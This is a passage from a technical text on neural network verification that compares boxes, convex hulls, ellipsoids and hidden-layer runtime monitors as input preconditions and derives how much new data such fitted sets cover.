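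Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to turn altered records back into working phishing pages. They took 11 real pages that a model had detected and edited them by hand to match the output of each attack. Their best attacks led to working pages that evaded the model in about 55% of cases. Adding the mined rules gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of link on a page.

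## Fitting boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids to training data

When nobody can write down the rules that connect a network's inputs, an engineer can enclose sample data in a geometric shape and use the shape as the precondition. This requires no expert and no model of the system, but the result depends on the sample, and the choice of shape determines which unseen inputs the precondition includes.

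The two-sensor network f = |x₁ − x₂| shows how much the shape matters. Suppose the engineer has four readings, (0, 0.1), (0.1, 0), (0.9, 1) and (1, 0.9), and wants to prove f ≤ 0.2. The sensors differ by 0.1 in every reading, so the property holds on all four.

### Boxes

A minimum-maximum box runs from the smallest to the largest value of each input. With n data points and d inputs, building it takes about 2 × n × d comparisons, and testing whether a new point lies inside takes 2d. Every verifier accepts such a box. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) note that verification always assumes such bounds, inferred from data, for any input that a specification leaves unconstrained. They also translate "and", "or" and "not" in a precondition into intersections, unions and complements of boxes. An engineer can therefore exclude a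 smaller box from a larger one, and the remainder splits into at most 2d boxes.

For the four readings, the box is the whole unit square, so the verifier again refutes f ≤ 0.2 at (1, 0). Separate limits on x₁ and x₂ can't express that the two values stay close together.

A box on rotated axes can follow the directions in which the data extend. To find these directions, the engineer puts the data in a matrix with one row per point and applies singular value decomposition, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how far the data extend along them. The box uses these directions as its axes and runs from the minimum to the maximum along each. The computation time grows roughly with nd². To test a point, the engineer rotates it and compares each coordinate with its limits. A verifier that accepts only ordinary boxes can still use the set, because the rotation is linear and can be built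 into the first layer's weights. In the example, the new axes run along and across the diagonal. The box is a narrow rectangle with an area of 0.18, and f never exceeds 0.1 on it.

### Convex hulls

The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains the data, and it consists of all weighted averages of the data points. A point z lies in the hull of p₁, …, pₙ if there are weights that satisfy

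*w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ = z, w₁ + … + wₙ = 1, every wᵢ ≥ 0.*

Finding such weights is a linear programming problem, which standard solvers handle quickly even for thousands of points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) uses this kind of test to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation.

The four readings are the corners of a rectangle, so their convex hull is the same as the rotated box. Its constraints are |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1 and 0.1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.9, which are enough to prove f ≤ 0.1. The hull covers 95% of the strip of valid readings but leaves out the two ends of the strip, including the reading (0, 0).

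A verifier can take a hull as a list of linear inequalities, one for each facet. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) describes a verifier whose input set can be any convex polytope, a shape with flat faces. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that version 1.0 of the standard query format could not express linear arithmetic constraints such as these, and that version 2.0 added them in 2026. Every benchmark in the competition's regular track still has a version 1.0 form, so none depends on such constraints.

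The number of facets is a more serious obstacle. In the worst case, the hull of 3,400 points in 30 dimensions has more than 10⁴⁰ facets. In *DeepHull*, Balestriero, Wang and Baraniuk computed exact hulls of 100,000 random points and found the computation prohibitive beyond nine dimensions. Some hulls have few facets despite having a huge number of corners, but ordinary data lack the structure that makes this possible. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives the example of DNA sequences with each letter encoded as four 0-or-1 inputs. The hull of all 4ⁿ sequences of length n is described by just 4n inequalities and n equations.

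Their alternative is to train a small network whose output is negative inside a polytope and positive outside it. In three dimensions, about 92% of the learned shape lay inside the true hull, and the shape covered 92% of the hull. In seven dimensions, both figures fell to 78%, so a precondition based on that shape would leave out about a fifth of the hull's volume.

The engineer can avoid facets by making the weights w₁, …, wₙ the inputs. An extra linear layer in front of the network computes the weighted average, and the precondition requires only that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* cites evidence that input sets of this form can tighten a verifier's approximations. However, the network now has one input per data point, so 30 inputs could become 3,400.

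A hull also needs enough data. Seven points in a 30-dimensional space span at most six dimensions, so their hull has no volume. Barbiero and colleagues note that a new point will almost never fall inside such a hull. A flat hull makes it hard to report a valid counterexample, because the 2026 competition rules require counterexamples to meet the input constraints exactly, and rounding will usually move a point off the hull.

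### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid has a smooth boundary and needs only one constraint:

*(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ r²*

For a covariance ellipsoid, μ is the mean of the data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the inputs vary together. The engineer chooses r large enough to include the data. Computing Σ takes about nd² operations and inverting it takes about d³, after which each membership test takes about d². The minimum-volume ellipsoid is the smallest ellipsoid that contains the data, and finding its centre and axes requires iterative optimisation. Both methods need more than d data points; otherwise the ellipsoid is flat.

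The two ellipsoids coincide for the four readings because the data are symmetric. The constraint is

*(x₁ + x₂ − 1)²/1.62 + (x₁ − x₂)²/0.02 ≤ 1,*

an ellipse with an area of about 0.28. The difference |x₁ − x₂| is largest when the first term is zero, so f reaches √0.02, or about 0.14, and the property holds. The ellipse also extends to readings of about 1.14, beyond the end of the sensors' scale, but the engineer can remove these by adding the range of each sensor to the precondition.

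Most verifiers don't accept this quadratic constraint, but the engineer can enclose the ellipse in a rotated box instead. In the example, this increases the area to 0.36 but leaves the maximum of f at 0.14, so the proof still succeeds. In higher dimensions, most of the box's volume lies outside the ellipsoid, just as most of a cube's volume lies outside the ball it encloses.

### Outliers, trimming and margins

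We now add a fifth reading, (0.75, 0.25), taken while one sensor was faulty. The last row of the table uses two boxes, one around the cluster at each end of the diagonal. The outlier is equally far from both clusters, and the result is the same whichever it joins.

| Shape | Area, four points | Area with outlier | Largest f, four points | Largest f with outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-maximum box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
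| Rotated box | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Convex hull | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum-area ellipse | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Boxes around two clusters | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The minimum-maximum box doesn't change because the faulty reading lies within each sensor's existing range. If someone had recorded 1.0 as 10, the box would have become ten times as wide. The hull grows only towards the outlier. The ellipse also grows on the opposite side, where it now includes (0.35, 0.65), although the two sensor readings differ by at most 0.1 in every data point there. The rotated box tilts because the outlier changes the directions of its axes.

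Trimming removes extreme points before fitting the shape, and its success depends on how the engineer measures "extreme". The faulty reading is the closest of the five to their mean by ordinary distance, so trimming the most distant point would discard a good reading. Cutting off the highest and lowest values of each sensor would fail for the same reason. The faulty reading is the most extreme under a distance based on the covariance matrix, as in the ellipsoid's constraint.

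Even a suitable distance can't distinguish a fault from a rare but valid input, and trimming a valid input makes X too small. A safety margin moves the boundary outwards to cover valid inputs just beyond the data. For example, the engineer could widen the four-point hull to the full band |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.2, which contains every valid reading and still allows the proof. The shape of a fitted set alone doesn't determine how often new data fall inside it, which is a statistical question.

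### Gaps between clusters

A convex shape contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so it fills the gaps between clusters. The four-point hull includes (0.5, 0.5), although no reading in the training data lies within 0.6 of it. The gap contains valid readings in this example, but with other data it may contain only impossible inputs. For example, the midpoint between a tenant and a homeowner is a loan applicant with both housing flags at 0.5, and the midpoint between images of two different digits is an image of both digits overlaid.

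To exclude the gaps, an engineer can divide the data into clusters and fit a shape to each. A common clustering method is k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. A point belongs to the fitted set if it lies in any of the shapes. The verifier can check the property on each shape in a separate query, or on all of them in one query whose precondition joins the shapes' constraints with "or".

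Clustering also excludes valid inputs that lie between clusters. In the example, the two small boxes cover only 11% of the valid strip, while the hull covers 95%. The result depends on the number of clusters, k. One cluster gives a single convex shape, while one cluster per data point leads back to small balls around the training data.

### DeepSafe

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses the labels to determine the number of clusters. It starts k-means with as many clusters as there are labels, and keeps splitting any cluster that contains points with different labels until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster becomes a ball around its centre, and the verifier checks whether the network gives the cluster's label to every point in the ball.

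The method sets each ball's radius to the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre, instead of the largest. Some of the cluster's data therefore fall outside the ball, but the true label is most likely to change near the cluster's edges.

For one of the ACAS Xu networks, Gopinath and colleagues clustered about 2.66 million labelled inputs. This gave 7,100 clusters with more than one point and 146 with a single point. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours each:

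| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against every wrong advisory | 18 |
| Proved safe against some, timed out on the rest | 9 |
| Timed out without any result | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These figures account for only 36 of the 40 clusters. The network's developers advised that a counterexample was more likely to be valid if it had the same speeds and intruder heading as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. When the team added this restriction, the counterexamples disappeared in two of the six clusters. Experts confirmed that the counterexamples in the other four were genuine errors, but considered them borderline and of little importance.

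The 18 proofs cover only part of their clusters. The team clustered the data by Euclidean distance, but Reluplex could not encode a Euclidean ball, so they instead verified the points whose absolute coordinate differences from the centre add up to at most the radius. This diamond-like shape lies inside the ball, so any counterexample found there is also in the ball, but in five dimensions it fills only about 5% of the ball's volume.

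The method did much worse on handwritten digits. Clustering 60,000 MNIST images produced 4,524 clusters with several images and 3,029 with only one. Reluplex found counterexamples in each of the ten densest clusters, and in eight of them it found one for every wrong digit.

### Boxes around sentences

Text has no natural box of valid inputs because sentences are discrete. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Most points between the embeddings don't correspond to any sentence.

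In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues studied small networks that screen messages to a chatbot. One detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another detects requests for medical advice. Each takes an embedding of 30 numbers as input. To build a region, the researchers take a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", generate variations, embed them all and fit a rotated box to the embeddings. The verifier then checks whether the network classifies every point in the box as the same kind of question.

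They compared these boxes with purely geometric regions. When a box around many questions also contained a sentence from the other class, their algorithm excluded that sentence by moving inwards the side that lost the fewest questions. The table shows results for the robot questions with ERAN, an approximate verifier. Volumes in 30 dimensions are hard to picture, so the third column gives the side length of a 30-dimensional cube with the same average volume.

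| Region | Number | Equivalent side | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box around all the questions, shrunk | 1 | 0.46 | 0% |
| Boxes around 50 clusters | 50 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Boxes around 250 clusters | 250 | 0.20 | 0.4% |
| Cubes around each question, ε = 0.05 | 3,400 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Boxes around each question and its word variations | 3,400 | 0.10 | 1.8% |
| Cubes around each question, ε = 0.005 | 3,400 | 0.01 | 88.7% |

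Both the size and shape of a region affect how easily it can be verified. Marabou, a more precise verifier, proved the property for 11.7% of the word-variation boxes but only 1.8% of the cubes of similar volume. Training the network on difficult points inside the word-variation boxes raised the proportion of these boxes verified to 45%. The smallest cubes are easy to verify, but they contain only about 2% of unseen variations.

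The medical questions were easier to verify. After similar training, the verifier α,β-CROWN verified 88% of the boxes, each drawn around a question and its rephrasings. Casadio and colleagues also tried zonotopes, the shapes produced by applying a linear map to a box. The verifier CORA verified 29% of the rotated boxes and 56% of the zonotopes. They report that the most precise verifiers don't support zonotopes, but an engineer could add the linear map to the network as an extra first layer and give the verifier an ordinary box. Rotated boxes remain the practical standard, and Ladner and colleagues list 1,080 sentence queries in the regular track of the 2026 competition.

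A proved box can still contain a sentence with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues tested for this using variations of sentences from the other class. They found none in the 989 medical boxes. For the robot questions, at worst 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained any. Those 3 boxes held 101 of the 40,270 variations, including "You a chump", derived from "Are you a chump?". The reported counts change with the network even when the boxes stay the same, so they appear to include only boxes with a proof. About 744 boxes had one, so the rate among proved boxes would be 0.4%.

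This measure doesn't detect variations whose meaning changed when they were generated for the boxes. Two people reviewed 50 rephrasings of robot questions written by a language model, and judged that 20% and 24% respectively no longer belonged to their assigned class. Casadio and colleagues then removed variations whose embeddings pointed in too different a direction from the original, which discarded a third of the rephrasings. After they retrained the network on the smaller boxes, the share of boxes proved rose from 16% to 22%. But the filter relies on the same embeddings as the boxes. If a sentence with a different meaning has an embedding close to the original's, the filter keeps it and the box expands to include it. A proof for that box then guarantees that the network will misclassify the sentence.

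## How much new data a fitted set contains

An engineer who encloses training data in a box or a convex hull needs to know how often the network will receive an input outside it, because the proof does not apply to those inputs. Coverage is the probability that a new valid input falls inside the set. For a box, a short calculation gives a lower bound on average coverage that holds for almost any data. A hull fitted to the same data can have much lower coverage, and in high dimensions it may contain no new inputs.

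### The minimum-maximum box

Take n independent samples of a single input from a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero, and then draw one more. All n + 1 values come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The new value is therefore the largest with probability 1/(n + 1) and the smallest with the same probability. It falls outside the range of the first n with probability

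*2/(n + 1).*

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. A new point with d inputs misses the box if at least one input is out of range, and the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The point therefore misses the box with probability at most

*2d/(n + 1),*

whether or not the inputs are correlated.

For five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and 10,000 samples, the bound is 10/10,001, or about 0.1%. At one reading per second, that allows about 86 readings a day that the proof does not cover. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers per image and 50,000 training images, so the bound is about 12%.

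The true figure for photographs is probably far lower. Pixel values stop at 0 and 255, so once the training images include both extremes at every position, the box contains every possible image and has perfect coverage. Coverage measures only whether X is too small, so an engineer needs separate evidence that it isn't too large.

### A guarantee for one training set

The bound 2d/(n + 1) is an average over all the training sets the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a worse box. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives results that also cover unlucky sets. In scenario optimisation, an engineer chooses numbers to minimise an objective, subject to one constraint from each sample. Fitting a box is a problem of this kind, because the engineer chooses 2d limits to minimise the box's total width while keeping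 every sample inside.

The average result is the same as before: the number of variables divided by n + 1. For a single training set, the probability of getting a box that misses more than a share ε of new inputs is at most

*Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to 2d − 1,*

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from n. With five inputs and 10,000 samples, this probability falls below 1% at ε = 0.19%. The engineer can therefore be 99% confident that the box misses at most 0.19% of new inputs, about twice the average bound. For CIFAR-10, the 99% figure is about 12.6%, hardly different from the average.

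Trimming outliers lowers coverage by a predictable amount. If the engineer discards the k highest and k lowest values of each input, a new value falls outside the remaining range when it ranks among the k + 1 highest or k + 1 lowest of all n + 1 values, so the bound becomes 2d(k + 1)/(n + 1). Discarding ten values at each end in the five-input example raises the bound from 0.1% to 1.1%.

These formulas assume that the engineer fixed the box's axes before seeing the data. A rotated box takes its axes from the training points but not from the new point, so the guarantee no longer holds. The engineer can restore it by using one part of the data to choose the axes and another to set the limits.

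New data can also test a fitted set of any shape. If 3,000 new independent inputs all fall inside an ellipsoid or a union of boxes, the engineer can be 95% confident that the set misses less than 0.1% of inputs, because a set that missed 0.1% would contain all 3,000 only about 5% of the time.

### Why a hull contains less

A similar argument applies to the convex hull. Suppose that we draw n + 1 points and treat one of them as new. It lies outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a vertex, or corner, of the hull of all n + 1. Every point is equally likely to be the new one, so

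*probability of missing the hull = expected number of vertices of n + 1 points / (n + 1).*

Bradley Efron published this identity in 1965. Buchta's *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) explains it this way for points spread evenly over a convex body, and *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) presents it for points from any probability distribution.

A box in d dimensions has 2d sides, and each side rests on one data point. Removing any other point leaves the box unchanged, so at most 2d of the n + 1 points can fall outside the box fitted to the other n. A hull has no such limit, because every data point may be a vertex.

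An engineer can estimate a hull's coverage without collecting more data by testing whether each training point lies in the hull of the others. The points that don't are the hull's vertices. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove that the fraction of training points that are vertices is close to the probability that a new point falls outside the hull, provided that the samples are independent and far outnumber the dimensions. For example, if 6,000 of 50,000 training points are vertices, about 12% of new inputs will fall outside the hull.

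The inputs a hull misses are the extreme ones. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, measure how extreme a point is by its Tukey depth, α, the smallest probability on either side of any flat cut through the point. In d dimensions, a hull needs between 1/(2α) and (3d + 1)/α samples to have an even chance of containing the point. The centre of a symmetric distribution in 100 dimensions has a depth of one half, so 602 samples are enough. If only one input in 100,000 lies beyond a point in some direction, the hull needs at least 50,000. In high dimensions, most points are extreme in some direction, even if each coordinate is ordinary.

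### Thresholds in high dimensions

A theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 indicates how many samples a hull needs before it contains anything new. If we draw fewer than about

*N = 2^(d/2)/d*

points evenly from a d-dimensional ball, then almost certainly every point is a vertex and none lies in the hull of the others. At d = 100, N is about 10¹³. The theorem is asymptotic: it describes the limit as d grows, so the figure for 100 dimensions is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

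*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) also uses N as the number of samples above which a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull. N is far too low for this. Slightly above it, only the first few points among trillions fall inside the hull of the others, which is almost no coverage. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reports the number of samples at which the hull fills most of the body, about d^(d/2) for a ball and 2.14ᵈ for a cube. Both thresholds are also asymptotic. The table applies these results to 100 dimensions.

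| Fitted set | Data | Samples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | any continuous distribution | 20,000 | at least 99% on average |
| Convex hull | uniform in a ball | 10¹³ | almost none |
| Convex hull | uniform in a cube | about 10³³ | nearly complete above this number |
| Convex hull | uniform in a ball | about 10¹⁰⁰ | nearly complete above this number |

No engineer can collect 10³³ samples. If valid inputs filled a 100-dimensional ball or cube evenly, a proof over the hull of any real dataset would cover almost none of the inputs the network receives in service. Real data are much less evenly spread, so experiments are needed to find out whether the hull of a real dataset also misses almost all new inputs.

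### Test images and the training hull

Even if data lie on a surface of few dimensions, as the manifold hypothesis proposes, the hull may still need many samples to cover new data. The number of samples depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with simulated points from a bent one-dimensional curve. As the curve extended into more dimensions, the number of samples needed to keep coverage constant grew exponentially, although a single coordinate was enough to locate a point on the curve. When they confined the data to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions to the surrounding space had no effect.

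The surface of a cylinder, for example, counts as three-dimensional here. In a loan dataset, the rule that total debt equals the sum of the separate debts removes one dimension, and so does the rule that the housing flags add up to 1. A non-linear rule, such as one that defines a debt ratio, generally removes none.

Balestriero and colleagues then measured how many real test images fall inside the hull of the training images. They converted each image into 512 numbers, using either a random linear map or a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They kept 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers, chosen at random. The last row of the table applies the formula 2d/(n + 1) to a box around 50,000 samples, the size of the MNIST and CIFAR training sets.

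| Data and representation | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random map | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST, trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, random map | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR, trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, random map | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet, trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Minimum average coverage of a box | 99.96% | 99.92% | 99.88% |

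A hull is therefore a reasonable precondition for about ten inputs but a poor one for 30, the number used by the chatbot-screening networks that Casadio and colleagues verified. The box has excellent coverage at every number of inputs, but it also includes the combinations of values that the hull excludes.

### How far outside the images lie

A small safety margin around the hull would include test images that were only just outside it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured each test image's distance from the hull by finding the closest weighted average of training images. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull. All CIFAR-10 test images were also outside the hull in a layer near the end of a trained network, where 64 numbers represent each image.

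In pixel space, the CIFAR-10 image furthest from the hull was about 3,500 away, in Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 255. The average distance between two training images, 4,838, is a more useful comparison than the hull's diameter, 13,621, which is close to the distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one (about 14,134). Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, describe the distances from the hull as modest because they range from 1% to 27% of its diameter.

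With a margin of 3,500, the precondition would include every test image. It would also include any training image with each of its 3,072 values raised or lowered by 63, a quarter of the full scale, in any pattern. The verifier would then be checking the network on heavily noisy images, and a proof would be very unlikely to succeed.

The hull itself contains images that the network handles badly. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each test image with the closest point of the hull, a classifier's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. Most of the replacements looked vague, and a person would have had trouble naming the object. For these photographs, the hull is a bad input set because it both excludes every test image and includes blurred mixtures that no camera would produce.

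Real test images do lie near the training data, although a convex hull in pixel space describes that closeness poorly. Yousefzadeh found that shuffling the pixels of all training and test images increased the distances to the hull by orders of magnitude.

### The dispute over interpolation

Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation as prediction inside the training hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They conclude that interpolation almost never happens in more than 100 dimensions, so networks that perform well must be extrapolating.

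Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that earlier researchers looked for the convex hull in the wrong space. On a curve, the points between two training examples lie off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull. If we measure position along the curve instead, the same points lie inside.

To find such a space, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, to reduce the 128 values in the last hidden layer of several trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers to 2, 4, 8 or 16. The classifier then made its decision from the reconstructed values. With four to eight values, it was about as accurate as before, and almost all test samples lay inside the training hull in the compressed (latent) space. With 16 values, about half did.

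The two sets of measurements are compatible, since Balestriero and colleagues also found most test images inside the hull when they kept only ten numbers per image. The disagreement is mainly about which space should define interpolation, and an engineer choosing an input set can use both results. A hull around eight latent numbers may cover new data well even when a hull around 3,072 pixel values covers none of it. However, a proof over the latent hull applies only to the network that takes reconstructed values as input. Extending the proof to the original classifier would require a limit on the reconstruction error.

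Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether being inside the hull predicts correct classification, using the 16-number space because it had many samples both inside and outside the hull. The distance to the nearest training point was a much better predictor. Samples far from any training point were more likely to be misclassified even inside the hull, while samples just outside it but close to the training data were usually classified correctly. One of the weaker CIFAR-10 models didn't follow this pattern under some measures of distance.

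This favours sets that stay close to the data over a single hull that fills the gaps between clusters. But small balls around training images are not sufficient, because the balls Geng and colleagues examined contained none of the test images. High accuracy near the data is also not a proof.

### When the data source changes

Every coverage figure here depends on new inputs coming from the same source as the training data. The derivation for the box relies on this when it treats the new value as equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. If the source changes, the formula still gives the same answer, which may be badly wrong.

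Suppose one input follows a bell curve and its highest value in the training data is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is typical for 10,000 samples. About 0.006% of new values exceed this limit. If a replacement sensor reads two standard deviations too high, 3.2% exceed it, more than 500 times as many. Collecting more data from the old sensor would not correct the error.

The samples also have to be independent. Ten thousand frames from 20 flights contain much less information than 10,000 frames from separate flights, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The formulas do not apply to a grid of encounter states chosen by an engineer, however fine, because the grid is not a sample of air traffic. They also do not apply when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can pick them from the uncovered 0.1%.

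Even with a stable source, the missed inputs may all belong to one rare group. If snow appears in 0.1% of a camera's images, a fitted set can exclude every snowy image and still have 99.9% coverage. An engineer who cares about snow has to measure coverage separately on a large enough sample of snowy images.

Retraining a controller also changes the source of the readings, because the new network may steer the system into different states. The engineer would have to record new readings with the retrained network in control before relying on the coverage bound again.

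## Sets fitted at a hidden layer and checked at run time

A box fitted to training images in pixel space contains almost any picture, and the convex hull of those images excludes nearly every new one. An engineer can instead fit a set around the values that the training data produce at a hidden layer. Cheng and colleagues did this for the Audi waypoint network because they could not write a condition such as "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels. A layer near the output has far fewer neurons than the image has pixels, and its neurons tend to respond to larger features of the scene.

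### Proving only the last layers

Split the network at layer l. The first part, h, turns an input x into the values of the d neurons at that layer. The second part, t, turns those values into the output, so f(x) = t(h(x)). The method has three steps:

1. Run the network on all the training data and record the range of each neuron i:

   *mᵢ = min hᵢ(x) − δ, Mᵢ = max hᵢ(x) + δ,*

   where δ is a small margin. These limits define a box B with d sides.
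2. Ask a verifier whether any point v in B makes t(v) an unsafe output.
3. In service, compute h(x) for each input and raise a warning if any hᵢ(x) lies outside [mᵢ, Mᵢ].

Suppose the verifier proves that no such v exists, and an input x passes the check. Then h(x) is in B, and the proof covers every point in B, so f(x) = t(h(x)) is safe. This argument doesn't depend on where x came from or whether it resembles the training data. The property holds for the whole accepted set A, which is the set of all x with h(x) in B, even though nobody has described A in terms of pixels. The proof doesn't cover inputs that fail the check.

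An engineer could avoid the monitor by calculating bounds on h(x) that hold for every possible image. Cheng and colleagues point out that these bounds also admit images that could never occur in the operational design domain, and the proof may fail because of those images. Either way, the verifier analyses only the layers after l, so the size of the image and of the earlier layers doesn't affect its analysis.

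For the two-sensor network f = |x₁ − x₂|, the proof of f ≤ 0.2 failed in input space because the minimum-maximum box around the readings (0, 0.1), (0.1, 0), (0.9, 1) and (1, 0.9) was the whole unit square. At the hidden layer, the same readings produce only the values (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0). With δ = 0, B is a square of side 0.1, and the output h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.2 on it, so the proof succeeds. The monitor accepts every reading with |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1, including the ends of the valid strip, which the convex hull missed. This example favours the method because the first layer already computes the difference that the property is about.

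The monitor can still reject valid inputs. The bound 2d/(n + 1) on the average share of new inputs that a box misses also applies to hidden values, where d is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs used to set the limits. The engineer has to set the limits with inputs that the network did not train on, because training may have shaped the hidden values of its training examples. With 40 neurons and 10,000 such inputs, the box misses at most 0.8% of new inputs on average.

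### Conditions about the scene

A rule such as "when the road bends right, never steer far left" applies only to some images. Cheng and colleagues had people label images by whether the condition held, then trained a small classifier c to predict the label from the neuron values at layer l. They call c an input property characterizer. The verifier now looks for a point v in B where c(v) = 1 and t(v) is unsafe.

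If c were always right, the proof would cover every image of a right bend that passes the monitor. Since c can make mistakes, there are four cases, which occur with the probabilities α, β, γ and 1 − α − β − γ:

| | Road bends right | Road doesn't bend right |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | α: the proof applies | β: the proof applies but nobody needs it |
| c = 0 | γ: the rule applies but has no proof | 1 − α − β − γ: the rule doesn't apply |

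The errors in β only make the proof harder, because the verifier has to cover more values than necessary. The errors in γ leave a gap in what the proof covers, so Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee, with probability 1 − γ. They require c to classify all its training images correctly, so an engineer has to estimate γ on new images.

The figure 1 − γ can look better than it is because it averages over all images, including those without a bend. If 5% of images show a right bend and c misses a fifth of them, then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, but 20% of the images the rule is about have no proof. The fraction γ/(α + γ) measures this share.

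### The Audi case

The Audi network ran as a standby for a conventional perception system. Its training data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. The layers near the output used only ReLU and batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear rescaling after training, so exact verification was feasible.

Cheng and colleagues proved, subject to the monitor, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight in the same situation, and suspected the network itself was at fault. The second property is harder to satisfy because a gentle bend requires nearly straight steering.

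They could not state a property for some conditions. When they trained a characterizer to detect traffic in adjacent lanes, it performed little better than chance. They attribute this to networks discarding information that their output doesn't need, as this one could compute a waypoint without information about the neighbouring cars. They suggest looking for counterexamples by collecting more data or perturbing images.

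Boxes were often too coarse for the proofs because they allow every combination of neuron values within their bounds. In some cases, the team also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of adjacent neurons in the layer. These limits exclude combinations that a box allows, as the diagonal strip did in the two-sensor example. The constraints are linear, so verifiers can handle them, and the monitor can compute all the differences with one instruction.

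A layer of d neurons has d(d − 1)/2 pairs, of which only d − 1 are adjacent. The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so the most useful relation may be between two that are not adjacent. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) tried constraints on every pair for a digit classifier. The monitor took 121 seconds with these constraints and 2 seconds with boxes.

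### Clusters, patterns and tolerance

A single box also covers the gaps between groups of hidden values. Henzinger and colleagues sort the correctly classified training inputs by class, cluster the hidden values within each class, and draw a box around each cluster. At run time, the monitor accepts a prediction only if the hidden values lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons. Four correctly classified inputs form two clusters, near (0.15, 0.11) and (0.74, 0.66). Two inputs that the network wrongly assigned to the same class lie between the clusters, at (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). Drawing a separate box around each cluster excludes both errors, which a single box around all four correct inputs would contain. The method also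 builds a box around the errors so that the monitor can detect values typical of a wrong prediction.

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off, so each input produces a string of ones and zeros. For each class, the monitor stores every string that correctly classified training inputs produced. It uses a binary decision diagram, which saves space by merging the parts that different strings share. Looking up a new string takes at most one step per neuron. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for large layers the engineer monitors only the neurons that most influence the class score.

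The monitor can also accept strings that differ from a stored one in a few places. If 001 is stored, for example, a tolerance of one adds 101, 011 and 000. For a digit classifier with 40 monitored neurons, 7.66% of validation images triggered a warning, and a tolerance of two reduced this to 0.6%.

A verifier can express an on-off string as linear constraints, but these constraints put no upper limit on a neuron that is on, so a value a thousand times larger than any in training would still match. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses two bits per neuron, which distinguish four intervals instead of two and can also represent a minimum and maximum.

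Box monitors can have a similar tolerance. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes one that sets each neuron's limits a fixed number of standard deviations from its mean and warns only if more than, say, two neurons are outside their limits. This reduces false alarms, but the proof no longer covers every input the monitor accepts, because some have hidden values outside B. To cover them, the verifier would have to let any two neurons leave their limits. A layer of 40 neurons has 780 such pairs, and the property may well fail if two neurons can take any value.

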